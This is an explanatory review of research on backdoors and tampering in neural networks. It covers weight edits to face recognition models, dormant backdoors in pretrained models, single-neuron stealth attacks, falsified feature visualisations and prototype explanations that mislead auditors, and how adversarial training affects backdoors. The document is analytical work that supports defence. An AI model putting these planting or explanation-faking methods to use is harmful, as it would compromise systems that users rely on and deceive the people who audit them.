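A system that has to tell look-alikes apart needs a stricter threshold, and more of the widened cone then falls outside it. Zehavi and colleagues suggest that choosing the threshold on look-alike pairs would reduce the harm from merging, even if such pairs never occur in use. A stricter threshold also makes shattering slightly more effective, so an operator cannot guard against both by adjusting the threshold. Even at the lowest rate in the table, two out of three attempts at impersonation succeed.

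According to the abstract, benign accuracy, meaning accuracy on everyone except the attacked people, falls by less than 0.05 percentage points in most cases. That holds for a narrow majority, 12 of the 22 settings in which a model carried a single backdoor, and the largest loss was 0.19 points. All of these losses are tiny, since 0.05 points is three pairs on a test of 6,000.

An owner could expose either backdoor by comparing a few photographs of the person the attacker chose, but would have to know who that was. A shattered class might be noticed sooner than a merged one, because an employee whose face never opens the door will complain, although a person hiding from a watch list will not.

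Several backdoors can coexist in one model. Zehavi and colleagues applied ten shattering edits one after another, computing each as if the model were clean, to imitate attackers who do not know about each other. The failure rate for each of the ten celebrities stayed above 96 per cent and within 1.01 percentage points of its value with that backdoor alone. Benign accuracy fell by 0.48 points to 98.87 per cent. Four merged pairs in one model gave false-match rates of 97.91 to 99.07 per cent. This coexistence is unusual, because backdoors planted by training tend to fade when the model is retrained on other data. It is possible here because each edit removes a different direction out of 512. However, removing several directions also removes every combination of them, so recognition of other people worsens with each edit, which limits how many backdoors a model can hold.

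The projection also changes the weights in a detectable way, because it reduces the rank of the last matrix, which is the number of independent directions its output can take. The noise of ordinary training makes full rank very likely, so reduced rank is good reason for suspicion. An owner can check the rank with standard linear algebra, without any photographs. Full rank does not prove that a model has not been tampered with.

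These results are strong for such a simple change. Zehavi and colleagues report that an earlier attack on the weights of a face recognition model succeeded only about 37 per cent of the time on average. Their own tests used one network design with two sets of weights, and existing photographs rather than live cameras.

### Tampered models that users train further

FaceNet's users may run a published model unchanged, but others train a downloaded model further, often without being sure where it came from, as *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that as early as 2016, 2,220 of 16,167 active machine-learning projects on GitHub used at least one of five popular image networks.

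Ji and colleagues used tampered feature extractors to test whether a user's own training erases what an attacker planted. Their attacker publishes an extractor without knowing the user's classifier, training method or data. The attacker wants one particular input, such as one patient's skin photograph, to receive a chosen wrong label, and has a single example from that label's class. The attacker does not have to add anything to the input, but the attack works only on that input and slightly noisy copies of it.

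They built systems for skin cancer screening, speech recognition and face verification on the tampered extractors and trained every layer on new data. The chosen input got the wrong label in 98, 96 and 97 per cent of trials respectively. On other inputs, the accuracy of the tampered systems was within 0.6 percentage points of that of clean ones, a difference that randomness in training could easily explain. In the skin cancer test, the success rate levelled off at around 96 per cent after 400 passes through the data. Changing the classifier on top had more effect, and one design reduced the success rate to 80 per cent. They also tampered with part of a steering system that used three cameras, and its squared error on the chosen scene rose to 0.22, compared with an average of 0.018 for the clean system.

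Nothing in the user's data directly corrects the error. In the 2018 frog experiment, by contrast, the single poison was itself a correctly labelled training image. Ji and colleagues add that large networks have enough spare capacity to memorise one odd input without affecting how they handle other inputs. Removing half of the extractor's filters weakened their attack but also made the face system much less accurate.

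*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a latent backdoor, which targets a class that the published model does not yet have. The attacker chooses a person who is missing from the model's list of labels, then alters the extractor so that any photograph with a small pattern in one corner gets nearly the same features as that person's photographs. Tests of the published model cannot reveal the false label, because the label does not exist yet. When a user adds the person as a new class and trains the last layers, those layers learn to assign these features to that person, so they assign the marked photographs to the same person too. This is another feature collision, but the attacker builds it into the extractor instead of into a training image.

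The attacker needs pictures of the chosen class but no access to the user's data or training. Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. In each, the user kept the early layers frozen, as the supplier recommended. The success rate was 96.6 per cent for handwritten digits and 100 per cent for traffic signs, faces and irises. It was also 100 per cent when the pictures of the chosen class were smartphone photographs of American stop signs and the user trained on a separate collection. With only one picture of the chosen class, average success ranged from 46.6 to 92.4 per cent across the four tasks.

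In three of the four tasks, the user's model was slightly more accurate than one built on a clean extractor. In the fourth, face recognition, accuracy was 91.8 per cent instead of 97.4. Yao and colleagues call the accuracies comparable, but a developer who had a clean model for comparison would probably notice the 5.6-point gap.

The latent backdoor was much more fragile than the fault that Ji and colleagues planted. In a 16-layer face model with the backdoor at layer 14, the attack's success rate fell to zero once the user retrained any earlier layer. However, this defence made the model less accurate as Yao and colleagues retrained more layers on the same small dataset, and people reuse models because they have little data. The two studies used different networks, data and triggers, so comparing them does not explain why one fault survived full retraining and the other did not. A pattern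 that has to work on any photograph may depend on more of the extractor staying unchanged than one memorised image does.

The most extreme defence is to reset all the weights to random values and retrain the model on clean data. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment on ImageNet in which this cut the success of an ordinary weight backdoor to below 2 per cent, while a backdoor built into the network's architecture kept 96.2 per cent. But discarding all the weights defeats the purpose of downloading a trained model.

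In later work, the user's training became part of the attack instead of an obstacle to it. *Dormant Backdoor*, presented by Li, Wang and colleagues at the 2026 AAAI conference, describes a backdoor that stays inactive in a released pretrained model until a user fine-tunes the model on clean data. The trigger is a faint pattern added to the image. The attacker needs only a public dataset, whereas Yao and colleagues' attacker had to collect pictures close to the user's task. The attack relies on the fact that pretrained networks represent a common concept such as "dog" in similar ways across datasets, and that fine-tuning tends to change weights in similar ways across tasks.

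Li and colleagues used a version of CLIP, an image-and-text network. They prepared the backdoor on ImageNet and then fine-tuned the model on five other datasets. For comparison, they did the same with older backdoors, including the 2017 method of Gu and colleagues. The table gives attack success rates before and after the user's fine-tuning.

| User's dataset | 2017 method, before | 2017 method, after | Dormant backdoor, before | Dormant backdoor, after |
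|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 91.2% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Flowers102 | 99.5% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Food101 | 99.8% | 40.2% | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| OxfordPets | 99.4% | 57.0% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.9% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

In the middle columns, fine-tuning on clean data nearly removed the older backdoor on one dataset but left it working on most marked images on two others, so a user cannot rely on fine-tuning to remove it. Fine-tuning made the dormant backdoor more effective on every dataset. Clean accuracy after fine-tuning stayed within about two points of a clean model's.

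Li and colleagues also varied the user's method. The success rate was 96.5 per cent when the user trained all the weights and never fell below 94 per cent. These checks look less demanding than the main test, because their baseline figures match those from an easier setting in which the attacker prepares the backdoor on other classes from the user's own dataset. The standard setup also gave the user only 16 training images per class, and a user with far more data might change the weights more. The attack works only if the user's task includes the class the attacker has chosen. The task always did in these experiments, because the target was the first class in each dataset.

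### Changing a single neuron

The size of a weight edit is a poor predictor of its effect. The adversarial parameter attack spreads small changes over the whole network, which lowers robustness while roughly preserving accuracy. A stealth attack can work by adding or replacing one neuron. Gradient Slingshots fine-tunes a network to alter what one neuron appears to represent in feature visualisation. Language models can also write the edits, and in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) these reduced clean accuracy about as little as poisoned fine-tuning did.

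In *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks* (2023), Tyukin, Higham and colleagues consider a model owner who keeps a secret validation set and checks that the model's outputs on it have not changed. The attacker, perhaps a disgruntled member of the development team, can edit the model but has never seen that set. The attack succeeds if the model gives one chosen trigger input the label the attacker wants and the owner's check detects no change.

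A ReLU, a common type of neuron, outputs zero unless its weighted inputs and bias sum to more than zero. It therefore outputs zero for every input on one side of a flat boundary in feature space. If the trigger lies on the active side and the owner's whole validation set lies on the other, an added neuron changes the trigger's score and contributes exactly zero on the validation set. *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020) had already shown that with a ReLU the altered model can match the original perfectly on such a set.

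The 2023 paper proves how likely this is. Because the attacker does not know the validation images, the direction in which the neuron responds is chosen at random. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given point, so there is only a small chance q that the neuron fires on a particular validation image. With M images, the chance that it fires on at least one of them is at most M × q, which gives

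probability of success ≥ 1 − Mq.

Doubling the number of validation images only doubles Mq, whereas q shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows. When the feature space is large, an owner therefore cannot realistically detect the tampering by testing more images. Tyukin and colleagues prove the same bound for a trigger whose features must lie near those of a chosen image.

Both theorems depend on conditions that a real network may not meet. The attacker must know a radius that contains all the validation features and be able to find an input whose features are close to a chosen point. In one worked example with 200 features and 2,500 validation images, the guaranteed probability of success is 0.956 if the attacker's relative error in reaching that point is 1 per cent, but only 0.105 if it is 5 per cent. At 10 per cent the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. A third theorem,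 which assumes that the validation images are random draws without extreme clustering, still guarantees a probability of 0.886 at 10 per cent. The "inevitability" in the title is therefore conditional, though the paper notes that its bounds may underestimate the attacker's chances.

On CIFAR-10, adding one neuron succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. In the other seven, at least one of the 1,000 validation images made the new neuron fire. On handwritten digits, adding a neuron succeeded in all 20 attempts and replacing an existing one in 17 of 20. The CIFAR-10 network had 128 features, but only about nine were non-zero for a typical image, so the attacker had far fewer than 128 dimensions to work with. When Tyukin and colleagues restricted the attack on the digits to fewer dimensions, success fell to 10 and 8 out of 20, as the theory predicts. It recovered when they let the trigger's features lie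 further from those of the chosen image.

An attacker can replace a neuron because large networks contain many that do almost nothing. In the CIFAR-10 network, 85 of the 128 neurons in the relevant layer could each be removed on its own without changing any answer on the validation set. The paper therefore recommends pruning redundant neurons and using narrower layers.

Unlike merging classes, this attack redirects only one input and its close neighbours, so it would not make a classifier misread stop signs in general. It shows how little a fixed validation set can reveal about tampering, since the model's results on that set can stay exactly the same.

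Tyukin and colleagues also suggest computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, and comparing it with the hash of the trusted original. This detects a change to even one neuron, and would also detect an edited copy of FaceNet. Ji and colleagues note that the same model stored at 16-bit and 32-bit precision has different contents, so a publisher would have to certify each version separately. Hashes also do not help if the publisher is the attacker, as in the attacks on pretrained models. The user then has to judge the model from its weights and behaviour, and *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* cites a proof that some edited weights are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones.

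## Fine-tuning one output neuron to show another class

A user who does not trust a model's publisher can inspect the model's neurons individually. Feature visualisation is a popular method because it needs only the weights and produces a picture that a person can interpret. However, an attacker can fine-tune a network to make that picture false. In one published case, visualising the output neuron for "wolf spider" produces a picture of a Dalmatian. The network would label real Dalmatians as spiders if they also activated that neuron strongly enough; otherwise, only the explanation would be wrong.

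### Climbing from noise to a picture

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert set out the usual method in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The software starts from random noise and computes the gradient of the neuron's activation, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if the pixel's value went up. It then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

new image = old image + s × gradient

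Here s is the step size. Each step changes the image and leaves the weights fixed, which is the reverse of training. After many steps the image reaches a local maximum, where no small change raises the activation any further. A neuron's activation usually has many local maxima, so the final image depends on the starting image and the gradients followed from there.

Gradient ascent with no other constraints tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore usually represent the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, and randomly shift, scale or rotate it before each step. Only patterns that survive these random changes build up. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that a similar gradient ascent can generate adversarial examples.

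The images produced during gradient ascent look nothing like photographs. Training constrains the network's responses to photographs but does little to constrain its responses to these synthetic images, so an attacker can change those responses without doing much damage to the classifier.

### Reshaping the slope

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, fine-tune a network so that the climb for one neuron ends at an image t of the attacker's choice. They change the neuron's response only in the region through which the climb is likely to pass. In that region, the activation for an image x should be

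f(x) = C − (γ/2)‖t − x‖²

where C and γ are constants. This describes a smooth hill with its top at t. Its gradient is γ(t − x), which points straight at t from everywhere on the hill and is steepest far from the top. The steep slope near the start throws the climb towards t, hence the name "slingshot". The region consists of a zone around the usual starting points, a zone around t, and a "tunnel" that joins them.

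On this hill, each step multiplies the remaining distance to t by 1 − sγ. If sγ is 0.1, for example, less than 1 per cent of the distance remains after 44 steps. Bareeva and colleagues prove that the climb converges on t if it starts in the right zone and the steps are small enough. The proof covers only plain gradient ascent. The evidence for the versions people normally use, which add random shifts and rotations, is experimental.

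The fine-tuning minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

L = α L_P + (1 − α) L_M

The manipulation term, L_M, builds the hill. It takes sample points u from the tunnel and averages ‖∇f(u) − γ(t − u)‖², the squared difference between the neuron's actual gradient and the one that would lead to t. (For some networks, they matched the height of the hill instead of its slope.) The preservation term, L_P, keeps the network's responses to ordinary images as they were:

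L_P = w × average of (f_new(x) − f_old(x))² + (1 − w) × average of ‖g_new(x) − g_old(x)‖²

The first part measures the change in the chosen neuron's activation, and the second measures the change in g(x), the activations of its whole layer. The constant α balances the two terms of L, and w balances the parts of L_P.

In the two main cases, the ordinary images included photographs of the class that the neuron was supposed to show. The preservation term therefore penalised a stronger response to real Dalmatians, which a backdoor would need. The exception is t, a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The hill peaks at t, so the two terms could conflict over photographs that closely resemble it.

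### A spider neuron that shows a Dalmatian

The Dalmatian case used ResNet-50, a standard image network, with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy from 76.13 to 75.13 per cent. The new visualisation of the "wolf spider" neuron showed a Dalmatian's eyes and spotted coat and the green of the tennis ball, but did not reproduce the photograph's composition. In small networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, the visualisation was an almost perfect copy of the chosen image.

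Bareeva and colleagues measured the change using CLIP, the image-and-text network, on a scale where identical images score 1. The neuron's visualisation scored 0.53 against the Dalmatian photograph before the attack and 0.69 after it. Its match with the word "dalmatian" rose from 0.23 to 0.31, while its match with "wolf spider" fell from 0.29 to 0.23.

They also checked whether the neuron still detected wolf spiders, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph of a wolf spider activates the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph of something else. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

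The table shows what happened as they gave manipulation more weight. The third row is the main case.

| Weight on manipulation | Accuracy | AUROC, wolf spider | Similarity to the Dalmatian photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 76.13% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Very light | 76.07% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Main case | 75.13% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Heavier | 71.52% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Heavier still | 66.58% | 1.00 | 0.66 |
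| Very heavy | 52.09% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Almost all | 0.14% | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Increasing the weight on manipulation at first raised similarity slightly but lowered accuracy by several points. Further increases reduced both similarity and accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues suggest that drastic changes create extra peaks far from the chosen image, where the optimisation gets stuck. They also suggest that preserving the original features may help the network memorise the chosen image, because the neuron can learn to respond to parts of it, such as the Dalmatian's fur pattern and eyes.

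A test on a smaller network fits this explanation. Its "gondola" neuron was fine-tuned to show a series of images, and it best reproduced a bird on water with an outline like a gondola's. Plain colours and a sketch of a dog worked less well than ordinary photographs. Network size also mattered when the "cat" neurons of 16 networks were made to show a fish.

The attack also worked on ten other output neurons of ResNet-50, from "tench" to "ostrich". Each visualisation moved towards the Dalmatian, while the neuron's AUROC for its own class changed by at most 0.01. When the researchers attacked only the spider neuron, the visualisations of those ten neurons stayed much the same. They call the difference virtually nil, which is fair for nine of the ten, but the "hammerhead" visualisation's similarity to the original fell from 0.95 to 0.82.

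### Whether real dogs and penguins set the neuron off

Neither the one-point loss of accuracy nor the AUROC of 1.00 could reveal a backdoor here. The test set has 50 photographs of each of 1,000 classes, so mislabelling every Dalmatian would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Even if all 50 Dalmatians had activated the neuron more strongly than any wolf spider, the AUROC for wolf spiders could still have been 0.999, which rounds to 1.00.

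The photographs that activate the neuron most strongly are better evidence. Only one of the top 100 shows a Dalmatian, although it ranks first. Wolf spiders could fill at most 50 of those places, so there was room for many more Dalmatians if the neuron had come to respond to them in general. One real dog now activates the spider neuron more than any real spider, perhaps because the photograph resembles the one at the top of the hill. Bareeva and colleagues do not report whether the network also labelled that dog a wolf spider, which would require the spider neuron's score to exceed the Dalmatian neuron's.

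In their second case, they measure the response to the other class directly. They built a weapon detector from CLIP's image encoder and a small classifier that labels pictures "weapon" or "not a weapon". They trained the classifier with every assault rifle falsely labelled "not a weapon". They then fine-tuned the encoder so that the visualisation of its assault-rifle feature showed a gentoo penguin. This feature is a direction in one of the encoder's inner layers, not a single neuron. They found it by subtracting the average activations for random pictures from the average for rifle pictures.

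| Measure | Before the slingshot | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles labelled "not a weapon" | 100% | 100% |
| Other weapons labelled "weapon" | 99.30% | 98.04% |
| Feature's AUROC for assault rifles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Feature's AUROC for gentoo penguins | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of the visualisation to the penguin photograph | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Before the attack, the feature responded no differently to penguins than to other images. Afterwards, a penguin picture had a 62 per cent chance of activating it more than a random picture of something else (an AUROC of 0.62). The test used 40 penguin pictures, so the sampling error for an AUROC near 0.5 is roughly 0.05, and the rise is probably real. But it is small, since a feature that responded to penguins as it does to rifles would score close to 1. No penguin was among the 100 images that activated the feature most. With 40 penguins among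 some 50,000 images, luck alone would not have put one there, so this rules out a strong response to penguins in general but not a slight one.

The false labels alone caused the classifier to misread rifles, and this effect was complete before the slingshot was applied. The experiment also could not have shown penguins causing errors, because the poisoned classifier treats the rifle feature as evidence for "not a weapon", which is the right answer for a penguin.

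Gradient Slingshots therefore produces a false explanation and little or no backdoor. It resembles a backdoor in that the planted response appears only on chosen inputs, but those inputs are the synthetic images of the climb, which no camera would produce, and they mislead an auditor. The weapon detector does contain a real backdoor, triggered by any input from the assault-rifle class, but label poisoning created it and it works just as well without the penguin. The false picture matters because it hides the cause of the wrong answer. An auditor who traced the error to this feature and looked only at its visualisation would see a penguin, although the photographs that activate the feature most would still point to rifles.

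### Networks with added parts

The earlier study *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) falsified feature visualisations by adding a "fooling circuit" of six units to the network. One unit is a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during feature visualisation. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the response of, for example, a "feather" unit. When the input is synthetic, it passes on the response of a unit that detects doughnuts. In photographs, the circuit's output therefore responds only to feathers, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

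They copied the circuit for every output unit of Inception-V1, an older ImageNet network, and could swap the pictures for the whole layer or make every unit show the Mona Lisa. Accuracy fell from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent because the added classifier, which was right on 99.49 per cent of held-out images, sometimes mistook one kind of image for the other.

Geirhos and colleagues' second method needs no classifier and instead uses silent units, which output zero for every image in the training set. Visualisations usually produce much larger activations than photographs, so a unit with a high enough threshold stays silent on photographs and becomes active only while a visualisation is being optimised. Tyukin and colleagues' added neuron likewise contributed nothing on the owner's validation images. In ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues used silent units to give all 512 units of one layer nearly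 identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

Adding a circuit or a silent unit separates explanation from behaviour more cleanly than Gradient Slingshots does, because the network's original response to photographs stays in place. But anyone who compares the network with its standard design can see the extra parts. Bareeva and colleagues' fine-tuning shows that an unmodified architecture can give equally false pictures, though less precisely.

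Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in unmodified networks. They generated a visualisation for each output unit of Inception-V1, fed it back through the network and compared the activations in every layer with those for real photographs of the same class. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an unrelated class was. The similarity rose only in the last third. A visualisation can therefore activate the right output unit through a path that photographs hardly activate, which may be why an attacker can change the network's response to visualisations without much effect on its response to photographs.

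At best, feature visualisation finds the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activation. Suppose someone knows both inputs and their activations, and wants to predict the unit's activation for a new image. Guessing the midpoint of the range is wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no use of the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error, because for any network there is another with the same two extremes but a sufficiently different response in between. The visualisations cannot even guarantee a correct answer about whether the new activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. These are worst-case results, so a visualisation may still be informative about a particular network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for forming hypotheses about a unit, but not for confirming them.

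Other kinds of explanation have similar weaknesses. LIME and SHAP explain a single decision by testing how the model responds to altered versions of the input, many of which look unlike real data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model that makes discriminatory decisions on real data but responds differently to those test inputs, so its explanations look fair. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) alters the image without modifying the model, which changes CLIP's explanation maps but not its predictions.

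### Changing which photographs activate a neuron

Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking at the real photographs that activate it most, rather than at a synthetic picture. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that this evidence can be faked. Their result comes closer to a neuron that responds to real inputs of another class.

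They fine-tuned AlexNet so that photographs of goldfish would activate every channel of its fifth convolutional layer more strongly than any other training image. A second term in the objective kept the network's final output close to the original's. For many channels, goldfish then made up several or all of the ten photographs with the strongest activation. Other images that shared traits with goldfish also rose in each channel's ranking, so the channels had learned something more general than the specific photographs. The network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to 56.3 per cent.

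Here, real goldfish do activate hidden units that used to respond mainly to other things. But the second term trained the network to give the same labels as before, so images of a class can activate a hidden unit without changing the label. For a backdoor, the change would also have to give the wrong output neuron the highest output.

Each channel also kept much of its ordinary behaviour. The channels' rankings of a large set of images had an average correlation of 0.65 with their original rankings, where 1 would mean no change and 0 no relation. The synthetic visualisations hardly changed, even though the top photographs did. One channel's synthetic picture still suggested cats when most of its top photographs were goldfish. The reverse happened with the spider neuron, whose synthetic picture changed while its top photographs mostly stayed the same.

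Nanfack and colleagues showed how such a change could hide a fault. They fine-tuned the network so that the photographs that most activated 200 neurons related to people were more evenly balanced between men and women. The model's decisions remained about as unfair as before. For the class "baseball player", the gap between men and women in how often the model recognised them correctly was 76.9 percentage points before the attack and 73.1 after.

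A later attack, ProxPulse, changes both a channel's synthetic picture and its top photographs. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) fine-tuned all the channels of a layer to respond strongly to images very close to either of two chosen photographs. Most channels ended up with the same synthetic picture and the same top photographs. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5 per cent to 56.0 per cent when they attacked the fifth convolutional layer, and to 55.7 per cent when they attacked the fourth.

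The new pictures were false explanations to different degrees in the two layers. In the fifth layer, the channels' ranking of images had a correlation of 0.75 with their original ranking, so most of their behaviour was intact. In the fourth, the correlation was −0.28, so the channels had largely stopped doing what they did before, and the new pictures may partly show what they now do.

Bareeva and colleagues raise this objection to ProxPulse and tested the method on their own task with the spider neuron and the Dalmatian. ProxPulse did much worse than their method, Gradient Slingshots. Accuracy fell to 69.03 per cent in one version and 58.51 per cent in another, and the visualisation's similarity to the Dalmatian photograph rose by no more than 0.01. But the comparison favours Gradient Slingshots, because ProxPulse was designed for whole hidden layers and they applied it to a single output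 neuron.

Tracing the connections between neurons gives an auditor some protection. Nanfack and colleagues examined circuits, the small groups of channels in earlier layers that contribute most to a given channel. After ProxPulse, the circuit they examined kept at least half its channels in each earlier layer, and removing the weaker connections largely restored the original picture. They then designed another attack, CircuitBreaker, which did change the circuits, but it worked less well when they attacked several circuits at once and tried to preserve accuracy.

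### Birds explained by pictures of cars

Some classifiers are supposed to avoid these problems by making the explanation part of the decision. A prototype-based classifier stores prototypes, which are feature vectors taken from patches of training images. It compares the patches of a new image with the prototypes and computes the class scores from the similarities. The user sees the training patch each prototype came from, so the explanation for a bird's label might be that its wing resembles the wing of a bird in the training images.

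In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) made a classifier present images of cars as explanations for its bird classifications. They trained ProtoViT, a recent prototype-based design, to recognise the species in a standard collection of bird photographs. They then replaced each prototype with the most similar patch they could find in a collection of car photographs. The new vectors differed slightly from the old ones, so they retrained the final layer to correct the resulting errors.

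They tried this with three networks of different sizes. For comparison, they trained ProtoViT directly with car prototypes, and repeated the replacement with photographs of bird species not in the original collection. Each figure is the average accuracy on bird species over five runs.

| Network (weights) | Original bird prototypes | Trained with cars | Cars substituted later | Other birds substituted later |
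|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 (12 million) | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| DeiT-Small (22 million) | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| DeiT-Tiny (5 million) | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |

In the best case, the classifier's accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, from 87.2 to 85.7 per cent. Baniecki and Biecek compare the latter figure with the 85.8 per cent that ProtoViT's developers had reported, which makes the loss look negligible, but their own 87.2 per cent is the fairer baseline. The smallest network lost 6.7 points, which its owner might well notice. In the CaiT network, pictures of cars worked about as well as pictures of unfamiliar birds, so the pictures' content seems to have mattered very little there.

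This is possible because the scores depend only on a prototype's feature vector, and the picture is just a label for people. A patch of a car can have nearly the same features as a patch of a bird. In one example, the most important evidence for the species "least auklet" was the match between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Feature collision exploits the same weakness, but the attacker alters an image to create the match, while Baniecki and Biecek searched a large collection for an existing match.

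The labels remained mostly correct, so this manipulation also produces a false explanation. All the classes are bird species, so the original classifier would already label a photograph of a car as a bird, and the manipulation did not introduce that error.

The same paper reports real backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype-based design. Baniecki and Biecek trained it to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. The trigger was a small patch in a corner of the image, and they designed the attack to keep the explanation for a marked image close to the one for the clean image. With the best network for skin lesions, 91.0 per cent of marked images got the wrong class on average over three runs, and accuracy on clean images went from 87.6 to 87.5 per cent. The weakest result was on X-rays, where the attack succeeded 74.6 per cent of the time and clean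 accuracy fell from 82.2 to 76.9 per cent. In some of the failures, the explanation pointed to the patch.

Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models to resist attacks that substitute prototypes. Such a model first predicts a list of named concepts, which people have labelled in the training data, and then computes the class from them. It stores no picture that an attacker could replace, and a person can check each named concept against the image. Baniecki and Biecek knew of no study that had tested a backdoor against such a model, so its resistance to backdoors was still a conjecture.

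## What adversarial training does to backdoors

Adversarial training defends a network against adversarial examples by teaching it to ignore small changes to its input, but Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that it could also make the network easier to backdoor. Later work suggests that the effect depends largely on whether the changes used in training can destroy the trigger.

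### Features that survive the worst case

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label, δᵢ is the change to the image, and ℓ is the loss. The inner problem finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer problem adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. The usual way to approximate the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss. The adversarial parameter attack uses the same computation for the opposite purpose.

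*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, by Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), uses a simple model to show which features adversarial training favours. Inputs belong to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature averages 1 in the first class and −1 in the second. Many weak features average only η and −η, where η is much smaller than 1. Ordinary training uses all the features, and the best linear classifier gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of η.

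Suppose η is 0.1 and there are 300 weak features. An input from class +1 then has an average score of 1 + 300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4. If an attacker can shift every feature by 0.2, the strong feature's average drops to 0.8 and each weak feature's to −0.1. The average score falls to 0.8 − 3 = −2.2, which is on the wrong side of the boundary. Adversarial training with ε = 0.2 uses only the signal that remains after such a shift. Since only the strong feature still has any, the weights on the weak features go to zero. If the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of one third, the resulting classifier is right about 99 per cent of the time under attack, compared with less than 1 per cent for the ordinary one.

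Researchers call the two kinds of feature robust and non-robust, and a trigger can easily be robust. A white square on a dark corner changes the pixels by far more than a perturbation within a small ε can undo, and in the poisoned data it always comes with the same label. The outer problem also treats every label as correct, so if a poisoned image has a false label, adversarial training pushes the classifier to give that label to everything within ε of the image.

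### Networks that learned a weak trigger

Weng and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. They put a small patch in the corner of 5 per cent of the training images, all from the target class and correctly labelled. On CIFAR-10, that is half of the target class. They deliberately kept the attack weak by leaving out the extra changes that other clean-label methods make to help the network learn the trigger, because those changes might have interfered with adversarial training.

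| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

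The gap on CIFAR-10 was wider with fewer poisoned images. When only 1 per cent of the training images carried the patch, it succeeded 15.2 per cent of the time against the ordinary network and 88.9 per cent against the adversarially trained one. Weng and colleagues found the same pattern with other sizes and types of perturbation, with wider networks, and with interval bound propagation, a training method that can prove that no small change will alter a label. With 0.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this method raised backdoor success from 81.8 to 100 per cent, but it also cut clean accuracy from 88.7 to 50.8 per cent, which was probably too low for the network to be of much use.

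The two kinds of robustness did not always move in opposite directions. Adding denoising layers to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network raised backdoor success to 99.6 per cent without making the network any more robust to adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, a network with denoising layers and adversarial training classified 90.6 per cent of adversarial examples correctly, and the backdoor succeeded only 20.8 per cent of the time. The effect of adversarial training also depends on how weak the trigger is. Weng and colleagues' patch with false labels already succeeded on every marked image in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so adversarial training could not raise its success rate.

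To explain the result, they compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a prediction. The adversarially trained network's map more closely matched what a person would look at. They concluded that such a network relies more on robust features, and that a trigger provides a robust feature strongly linked to the target class.

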